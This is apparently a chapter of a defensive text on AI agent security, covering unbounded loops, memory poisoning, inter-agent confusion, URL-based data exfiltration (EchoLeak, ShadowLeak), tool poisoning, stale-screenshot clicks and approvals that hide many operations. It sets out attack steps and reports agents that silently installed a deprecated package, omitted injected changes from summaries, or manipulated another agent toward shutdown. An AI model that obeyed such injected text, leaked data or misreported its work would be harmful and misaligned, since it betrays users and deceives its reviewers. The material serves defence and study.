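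The number of trial calls also affects how well an agent detects malicious calls. In a separate test on 170 episodes, GPT-5.4 accepted every call after only one or two trials. With three trials it blocked 56% of the malicious calls but also rejected 29% of the normal ones, and it did best with six. The exposure calculation implies that an agent should read less, but an agent that cannot inspect a tool's code can learn about it only by using it.

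Suppose an outside company supplies the email assistant's `fetch_page` tool. The tool could return accurate pages for months and then change one bank account number. A provenance label would still correctly identify the supplier, but it would not show that the result was false. A developer should therefore be reluctant to give a tool's results more authority over payments just because the tool has been reliable for low-stakes information such as tram stops.

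### Loops that never end

The number of reads also depends on when the loop stops. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for agents whose loops have no reliable limit. Their program, IAL-Scan, analyses an agent's code without running it. It looks for feedback paths that can repeatedly call a model or tool, or keep adding to the agent's stored text, with no limit that covers the whole path.

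Hou and colleagues used a program called IAL-Scan to scan 6,549 Python agent projects on GitHub. It found 340 candidates, which a language model narrowed down to 74. Two researchers reviewed these and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, about 0.7% of the projects scanned. The other six candidates had limits that the program had missed.

The failures occurred in projects built with all eight frameworks that IAL-Scan supports. LangGraph projects had 23 and AutoGen projects had 22. The rest were in projects built with LlamaIndex (6), LangChain (5), CrewAI (4), OpenAI's Agents SDK (4), Google's ADK (3) and Semantic Kernel (1). These counts can't be used to rank the frameworks by safety, because they aren't adjusted for how many projects used each one.

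| Pattern | Failures |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error without a limit | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 |
| Conversations between agents without a limit on turns | 14 |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 |
| Messages that restart the agent without a limit | 7 |
| Other loops through delegation or evaluation | 5 |

One example was in an AI assistant that NVIDIA published as a template for developers. If the model returned an empty answer, the code added a request for "a real output" to the context and called the model again. The code didn't limit the number of retries, so if the model kept returning empty answers, the loop would continue and the context would grow with each call.

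Many developers let the model decide when to stop. This usually works, but the model's decision depends on its observations, and an outsider may have written some of them. An attacker could keep an agent reading through a series of pages that each say the answer is on the next one. Hou and colleagues therefore do not count a stopping condition as a limit if it depends on the model's output. Limiting one agent to ten turns also doesn't limit the whole system if another agent can restart the first indefinitely.

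The 68 cases are a minimum, because a review of alerts from two other methods found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. The reviewers confirmed failures by inspecting the code, so the count does not show how often such loops run out of control in practice. Most of the confirmed failures could run up large bills or tie up the model service, and 19 could also fill the context window.

If the harness limits an agent to N reads, the risk of exposure is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, provided the reads are independent and each carries the same risk p. The agent can still take unreasonable actions within that limit. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent instructed to check email and reply when appropriate answered the same messages repeatedly. A cap would have reduced the duplicates, but the agent also needed a record of which messages it had already answered. Its operators eventually told it to reply only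 to unread mail.

### Memory carries inputs into later sessions

A limit on one session does not help if the agent saves something harmful for the next. In February 2024, OpenAI introduced a feature that let ChatGPT remember details across conversations. Within three months of the rollout, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that text in an email, blog post or document could create permanent memories. Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity* quotes a report on his demonstration, in which ChatGPT recorded that its user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and insisted the Earth was flat.

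According to TechSpot, OpenAI closed Rehberger's first report because it considered the problem a safety issue rather than a security issue. He then built a more serious attack on ChatGPT's macOS app and named it SpAIware. The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) explains that the attack could continuously steal everything the user typed and every response, including in future chats.

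The attack passed through the loop twice:

1. In the first session, an untrusted document or website was the input. It contained a prompt injection, which caused ChatGPT to store malicious instructions in its memory. Storing them was the action.
2. In later sessions, the stored memory was the input. It caused ChatGPT to display an invisible image whose web address contained the user's data. Loading the image was the action that sent the data to the attacker.

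Between the two sessions, the system lost the record that the instructions came from an outsider. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that ChatGPT's memory would presumably count as a trusted source of the user's preferences, so third-party content should not have been able to change it. A boundary around the whole product would hide the memory as an input, as it hides the email assistant's notes.

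OpenAI released a fix in September 2024, but Futurism quotes Rehberger as saying that it addressed only the route for sending data to a third-party server. A false memory can do harm without sending anything out. In February 2025, the OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) reported that Rehberger and others had also planted false data in Gemini's long-term memory, using an injection that delayed the tool call. Deng and colleagues planted an invented rule in the memory of an OpenClaw agent, which then refused harmless requests in later sessions.

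Memory also lets risk accumulate across tasks. Suppose the email assistant has a 1% chance of being misled by outside text during each task. Without memory, being misled affects only that task, so the fiftieth task has the same 1% risk as the first. Now suppose that each time the assistant is misled, it also saves a false note that nobody deletes. The chance that it already has a false note when the fiftieth task begins is 1 − 0.99^49, or about 39%.

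The harness could preserve provenance by saving each note with the combined label of the context. A note written after the assistant read a stranger's web page would then remain untrusted in every later task.

### Messages between agents

When one agent sends a message to another, the first agent's action becomes the second agent's input. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could email each other, talk on Discord and edit their own memory and instruction files. The table shows five cases in which they lost track of where information came from or who controlled it.

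| Case | Action | Later input | What the agent or recipient no longer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing rules | Ash saved a link to a shared document in its memory | the document's latest text | who had edited it since |
| Shared rules | Ash sent the link to another agent, Jarvis | Ash's message to Jarvis | that an outsider could rewrite the document |
| False owner | Ash refused a researcher's requests in one channel | a message from the same researcher in a new channel, under the owner's name | the sender's user ID and the earlier refusals |
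| Supposed twin | an agent called Flux posted messages on Discord | the same messages, which Flux read back | that they came from itself and not from another copy |
| False emergency | Ash emailed a warning to its contacts | the warning in their inboxes | that an impostor, not Ash's owner, had made the claim |

A researcher had persuaded Ash to write the shared document with him as a "constitution" for the chat server. He later added "holidays" on which Ash was supposed to behave in particular ways. On one of them, Ash sent Flux manipulative emails to try to make it shut down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server.

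This attack differs from SpAIware because the harmful text did not have to exist when Ash saved the link. A check at that moment could have found a harmless document, which the researcher could still have changed the next day. To guard against this, the harness would need to save a fixed copy or treat the document as untrusted each time the agent opened it.

In the false owner case, the information Ash needed was available because Discord gives every user a permanent ID. When the researcher first changed their display name to match the owner's, Ash noticed that the ID was wrong. But Ash did not check the ID in the new private channel, and followed instructions to delete its memory files and give the researcher administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's ID in the agent's instructions so that it can verify the owner in any channel.

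The messages Flux misread, by contrast, carried its own user ID. Flux took them as evidence of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. The confusion lasted about six minutes. In another test, a researcher told Ash and Flux to keep answering each other's messages, and they did so for about an hour before stopping on their own.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. Its agents were early versions with unusually broad permissions, and the researchers ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly. The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to publish a fake system announcement with hidden instructions for other agents, and rejected similar instructions in an image.

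Cutting off communication between agents would also remove useful warnings. After a researcher asked both Doug and Mira to move files, Doug told Mira that the requests looked like an attempt to explore their systems. Mira replied that it would stop complying with them. But the researchers found no record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so it may not have affected any later session.

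## Operations that are both input and action

When Doug writes to Mira, the message is an action for Doug and an input for Mira. A single call can also be both for the same agent. When the email assistant calls `fetch_page`, it receives the text of a page, and the website's owner receives the address the assistant requested. An analyst who lists `fetch_page` only as an input will miss the information it gives the website's owner.

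A call that gives the agent input is also an action, whatever its name suggests, if anything outside the agent, including what someone else knows, would be different had the agent not made the call. "Outside" means beyond the outer edge of the harness. The note store counts as outside, as it does in the assistant's two lists.

The test flags more operations than an analyst needs, because almost every call leaves a record in someone's log. For example, `search_inbox` sends its search terms to the mail provider, but the provider already has the mail. The analyst also has to ask who learns something from the call and whether they should. If an assistant opens the same weather page every hour, the page's owner learns nothing about the inbox, because the requests would be the same whatever the inbox contained.

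### A web address can carry private data out

An attacker can steal data through `fetch_page` as well as through an image in a reply by getting the model to put private text into a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly record the addresses visitors request, so the attacker can read the data in the server's log. The chat may contain nothing sensitive, and the user may not notice the request if the application makes it in the background to load an image or preview a link.

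This request would count as safe under the standard for HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use to communicate. The standard defines a method as safe if the client neither asks for nor expects a change of state on the server. GET, which fetches a page, is safe in this sense, while POST, which typically submits a form, is not. The distinction lets search engines crawl the web, and browsers load pages in advance, without accidentally placing orders or deleting records.

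This definition covers only changes to the server's data, not what the server's owner learns. The standard treats disclosure separately and warns against putting sensitive data in URLs. A developer who lets an agent make any GET request because GET is "safe" therefore has no protection against leaks. The protection against changes is also incomplete, because confirmation links that take effect when opened break the rule. MCP's `readOnlyHint` also describes only changes, so it does not cover leaks either.

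### EchoLeak

The best-documented leak of this kind is EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot could search an employee's mail, files and chats and answer questions about them. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, it could not send email on its own, so the attack had to find another way out:

1. The attacker emailed an employee. The email's instructions seemed to address the employee and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injections let it through.
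2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search returned the attacker's email together with internal documents. The email covered many common office topics, which made it a likely match for many questions.
3. Following the email's instructions, the model took the most sensitive data in its context and put it into the address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's link filter did not recognise the format.
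4. The employee's application tried to load the image. It accepted images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request, and it passed the data to the attacker's server.

The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The email contained an instruction not to mention it in the answer, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. Ravia (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

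An analyst could easily have approved Copilot's two lists, because Copilot read private data and strangers' mail but replied only to its own user.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public in June. Neither company knew of any affected customers, so "Real-World" in the full title of Reddy and Gujral's paper refers to the product, not to an actual theft. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

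Reddy and Gujral's recommendations include marking text from outside the organisation and strictly limiting where an application may load content from. The marking is similar to Spotlighting, which adaptive attacks usually defeated. The loading limits are a better basis for a defence because they don't depend on the model. However, EchoLeak shows that a list of approved sites also has to account for what each site will fetch on behalf of others.

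ShadowLeak, a related attack that needed no image, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email directed the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The visit itself sent the data out. The attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' browsers and computers might have found no trace of it.

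Chat services can leak data in the same way because many of them fetch a preview of any link in a message. PromptArmor, a security vendor, reports that OpenClaw agents that talk to users through Telegram are exposed to this by default. The problem was already known on Slack in 2024. Willison (2024) relayed a fix from Rehberger, who noted that an application that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages.

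### Which addresses may an agent open?

Rehberger reported the leak through images to OpenAI in early 2023. He recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that OpenAI showed little interest in fixing it then, while Microsoft restricted image loading in Bing Chat that May. OpenAI's 2026 post describes a more general defence.

OpenAI rejected a list of trusted sites because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can begin at a trusted address and end at an attacker's. A strict list would also produce many false alarms, which can train users to click through warnings. OpenAI instead checks the exact address against an index of public web pages, which a crawler builds without access to any user's conversations or accounts. If the address is in the index, the agent may open it automatically. Otherwise, the agent has to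 try another website, or the user sees a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

Meta's advice for its hypothetical travel assistant, that it should open only addresses from trusted sources and none that it built itself, leads to different decisions:

| Address | Meta's advice | OpenAI's check |
|---|---|---|
| the hall's public directions page, linked by Dana | open it if Dana is a trusted source | open it |
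| a private document that Dana shares by link | open it if Dana is a trusted source | warn the user or look elsewhere |
| a public page linked in a spam email | do not open it | open it |
| an address that the assistant built from private mail | do not open it | warn the user or look elsewhere |

Each approach covers a weakness of the other. Meta's approach keeps out hostile public pages, while OpenAI's does not depend on judging whether Dana is trustworthy. A cautious developer could require an address to pass both checks, but this would block more links that users want.

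Even visits to public addresses can leak a little data, because the agent's choice of address carries information. If an attacker publishes 1,000 numbered pages and waits for the crawler to index them, each visit by the agent conveys up to log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. A six-digit login code has about 20 bits, so two visits can reveal it. With K public pages and at most N visits, the limit is N log₂(K) bits, so capping the number of visits to one site helps. This is still far less than an attacker could get from one long address containing the text of an email.

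Search queries are harder to restrict because the model has to compose them. A web search for a specialist in a rare illness must name the illness to be useful, which reveals to the search company that somebody is asking about it. OpenAI applies a similar mechanism to searches in Deep Research. If the mechanism detects that a search would send information from the conversation to a third party, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the search.

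### Tool descriptions and skills

A tool description defines what the model can ask the harness to do. It is also text from a supplier, and the model reads it before it does anything else. Tool poisoning is an attack that hides instructions in such a description. In an example from *The Model Context Problem*, a tool looks like a calculator to its user, but its description contains an instruction to read a secret key and pass it as an argument.

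A tool's description can affect the agent even if the model never calls that tool. Suppose somebody adds a calendar tool to the email assistant, and the tool's description includes an instruction to send a copy of every email to a certain address because company policy requires it. If the model followed this instruction, the harm would come through `send_message`, a tool from a different supplier with nothing wrong in its code or description.

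*The Model Context Problem* also reports results from MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark with 1,312 malicious test cases based on 45 real MCP servers. Of the 20 agents tested, the most vulnerable ran on OpenAI's o1-mini and followed the hidden instructions 72.8% of the time. More capable models tended to do worse because they followed instructions better. Developers have since trained models to resist injections, so these rates are probably out of date.

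Skills are also both input and action. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A skill for expense claims might explain which forms to use and where to send them. In Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), the security vendor Noma Security points out that a company can log each MCP call with its arguments and results. There is no comparable record of what a skill did, because its effect depends on the rest of the conversation.

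#### How common are poisoned tools?

The largest count comes from Ox Security, which sells software security products. Its *Plug and Pray* report covers 542,207 open-source components that it analysed between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine gives the main results:

| | Flagged MCP servers | Flagged agent skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

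Among the skills, 44% contained instructions for agents to send data out. These are shares of components that Ox had already flagged as suspicious, so the chance that a randomly chosen server is poisoned is much lower than 22%. Comparing the two rows is more useful. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss much of what Ox found and would be of little use for skills.

Two other counts use different definitions. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of agent skill marketplaces, found 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills (about 1.9%), although 13.4% had at least one critical security issue. The browser company Island scanned 33,563 published builds of MCP servers and found at least one "potential concern", a low bar, in nearly half. One tool description contained an instruction to keep a log hidden from the user. Island notes that this could do harm only if the harness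 offered the tool, the agent called it and the model followed the instruction. Both Ox and Island have a commercial interest in the problem.

One proposed fix is to record a fingerprint of every tool description that a person approves. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the text, so it no longer matches if the description changes later. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools*, combine this with a search for suspicious wording. Their scan caught all 20 poisoned tools they had planted and raised no false alarms on 42 real ones. The test was small and used attacks they had designed themselves, and they acknowledge that a plainly worded instruction could get through.

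A fingerprint doesn't help if the first version was already malicious. According to Ox, this was true in 82% of cases, presumably among the servers it had flagged. A 67% figure in the same report refers to servers that run on the publisher's own infrastructure, where nobody else can verify the code. A company can fingerprint the descriptions that such a server sends, but not what the server does with a call.

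#### Agents that install their own tools

Installing a tool is an action that creates new inputs and new actions. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports a Glow Labs study of coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an outdated MCP server. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the package name from the model's training data. The study included only such sessions, so it does not show how often agents choose outdated servers.

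In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a message that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. The input was correct and reached the model, but nothing in the harness connected it to the installation. Glow suggests that harness makers refuse deprecated servers or warn the user. Many harnesses also let a company run its own check before each command, and such a check would work without changing the model.

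### The page may change before the click

An agent that operates a screen receives a screenshot, and its model then chooses where to click. The browser agent in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), for example, views web pages and uses clicks and keystrokes as a person would. The page can change while the model is choosing, which may take several seconds. If an advertisement loads late and pushes the buttons down, a click intended for "Save draft" could land on "Send".

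The model chooses the action a_t from an observation of the outside world, which may change before the action takes effect. If a page changes at random about once a minute, the chance of at least one change during a five-second delay is 1 − e^(−5/60), or about 8%. Most changes are harmless, but an attacker who controls the page can choose when it changes. The page could show a harmless button until the agent has taken its screenshot, then replace the button.

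Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and it affects people too. Firefox briefly disables the confirmation button in some security dialogs when they appear. Without this delay, a website could time the dialog so that a click meant for the page lands on "Install".

Waiting makes the problem worse for an agent because its screenshot gets older. Instead, the harness can compare the page with the screenshot just before it clicks, and query the model again if the target has changed. A more precise method is to have the model name the button to click, so that the harness can find it even if it has moved. Both methods leave a short gap between checking the page and clicking.

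Only the system that carries out the action can close the gap completely. In HTTP, a client can send a change together with a code for the version it last read, and the server rejects the change if that version is no longer current. A shop could similarly accept an order only at the price the agent saw. Many websites offer no such check, so purchases and payments may need a confirmation page that the agent reads before it commits.

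Human approval can make the delay between observing a page and acting on it much longer. If the user takes ten minutes to approve a click, the page may have changed by then. The approval request should therefore state the intended effect, such as "buy one ticket for $40", and the harness should check that the click would still have that effect before carrying it out.

### One code call can hold many reads and writes

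Suppose the email assistant gets a sixth tool, `run_code`, which executes short programs that the model writes. The user asks it to send overdue invoices to the accounts department, and the model proposes this program:

```
for message in search_inbox("invoice"):
    text = read_message(message)
    if "overdue" in text:
        send_message("accounts@example.org",
                     "Overdue invoice", text)
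```

The model makes one tool call, and the user may see one approval request. If the search finds 40 messages, the program performs one search, 40 reads and up to 40 sends, for a total of up to 81 operations. A single SQL statement can also read and write, but a general program's next operation can depend on what it has just read.

The text of the invoices determines which emails the program sends, but it never enters the model's context before they go out. Anyone can get a message into the accounts department's mailbox by sending the user an email that contains "invoice" and "overdue". An analyst who lists only the inputs that reach the model will miss this channel, so the program's data needs its own entry in the list.

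A flaw in a tool can also make an approval cover far more than the user intended. One of the outdated MCP servers in the Glow Labs study lets an agent control a web browser. Help Net Security reports that a prompt injection could make the server start any other program on the machine instead, and the harness would allow this because the developer had approved web browsing. Glow had seen no attackers use the flaw, but nobody maintains the package, so its owners will not fix it.

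A coding assistant asked to examine code can end up running it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes an attack by researchers at the AI Now Institute that needed no special extensions or settings. The user only had to ask a coding assistant, in its automated review mode, to check a library that contained hidden instructions.

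Companies disagree about how much responsibility shifts to users when they approve a change. Ox Security reported that software for connecting to some MCP servers would run any command in the server's configuration file, even if the server then failed to start. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes Anthropic's reply that this is not a valid vulnerability, because the user must explicitly permit the change to the file. Ox answered that tens of thousands of developers cannot each be expected to find and fix the risk.

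Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a developer who knows the configuration contains a command. It is weaker if the user thinks they are only changing a setting, or if a website passes visitors' text into the configuration. In both cases, somebody has approved an input without knowing it would become an action.

The check is better placed inside the call. The harness can run the program in a sandbox and apply the reference monitor to every file, network connection and tool the program tries to use. For the invoice program, a policy could let it read messages and send up to ten emails to the accounts department. CaMeL also tracks where each value in a program came from. With these checks, even a long and complicated program does not need a single approval covering everything in it.

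### A reply is an action on its reader

An agent's reply to its user passes the test at the start of this section because it changes what the user knows. The reply may also be the agent's most powerful action if the user has permissions that the agent lacks.

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company planted false information in a PDF and a short public text file. A browser agent that read them claimed that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, or recommended an invented company that could supposedly cut the cost of training AI by a factor of 100. The hidden text also contained instructions to show something innocuous if the user asked for a summary, so asking for one before relying on the document would have falsely reassured the user.

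Meta counts misinformation in a reply among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection. This is right for a false claim about Gagarin, but not for a false bank account number if the user then sends money to that account.

An agent's output can also mislead the person who has to approve its work. NVIDIA describes an attack in which a compromised software library writes an instruction file for OpenAI's Codex agent. The file directs the agent to add a five-minute delay to the programs it works on and to leave the delay out of its summary of the proposed change. A reviewer who reads that summary may then approve the change.

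OpenAI concluded that this attack does not significantly add to the risk from a compromised library. This is a fair point about how the attacker gets in, since the library can already run code. But OpenAI gives less weight to the reviewer, who may trust a change from the company's own agent more than an unexplained change in an outside library. NVIDIA's proposed fixes include protecting the instruction file from changes and pinning each library to an exact version.

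Ordinary code in the harness should write approval requests from the actual arguments of the call. OpenAI's link warning does this when it displays the address the agent is trying to open. The model's explanation can still appear, but separately and with a label, so the user can compare it with what will happen. Similarly, a code reviewer needs the list of changed lines as well as the summary.

An agent's reply can also lead to new input, because the user may answer it. That answer carries the user's authority, even if the user is only repeating something false that the agent told them. If the assistant asks "Should I use Priya's new address?" and the user says yes, the false address from the newsletter now appears to have the user's endorsement. The harness should record the user's approval but keep the newsletter as the source of the address.

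| Operation | Input side | Action side | Error if the analyst lists only one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a web address | the text of the page | the site's owner receives the address and any data in it | as an input, it can send private data out without a check |
| Searching the web | the search results | the search company receives the query | as an input, it can disclose what the user is asking about |
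| Adding a tool or skill | its description or instructions enter the context | the agent can do new things | as a capability, its text escapes screening; as an input, its permissions escape review |
| Clicking on a screen | the screenshots before and after | the click affects whatever is there at that moment | as an action, it may go ahead on an outdated screenshot |
| Running code | everything the program reads, including data the model never sees | everything the program changes or sends | as one action, it can hide dozens of operations behind one approval |
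| Replying to a person | the person's answer or approval | the reader's beliefs and decisions change, and the application may load links | as harmless output, it can mislead the person who is supposed to check the agent |
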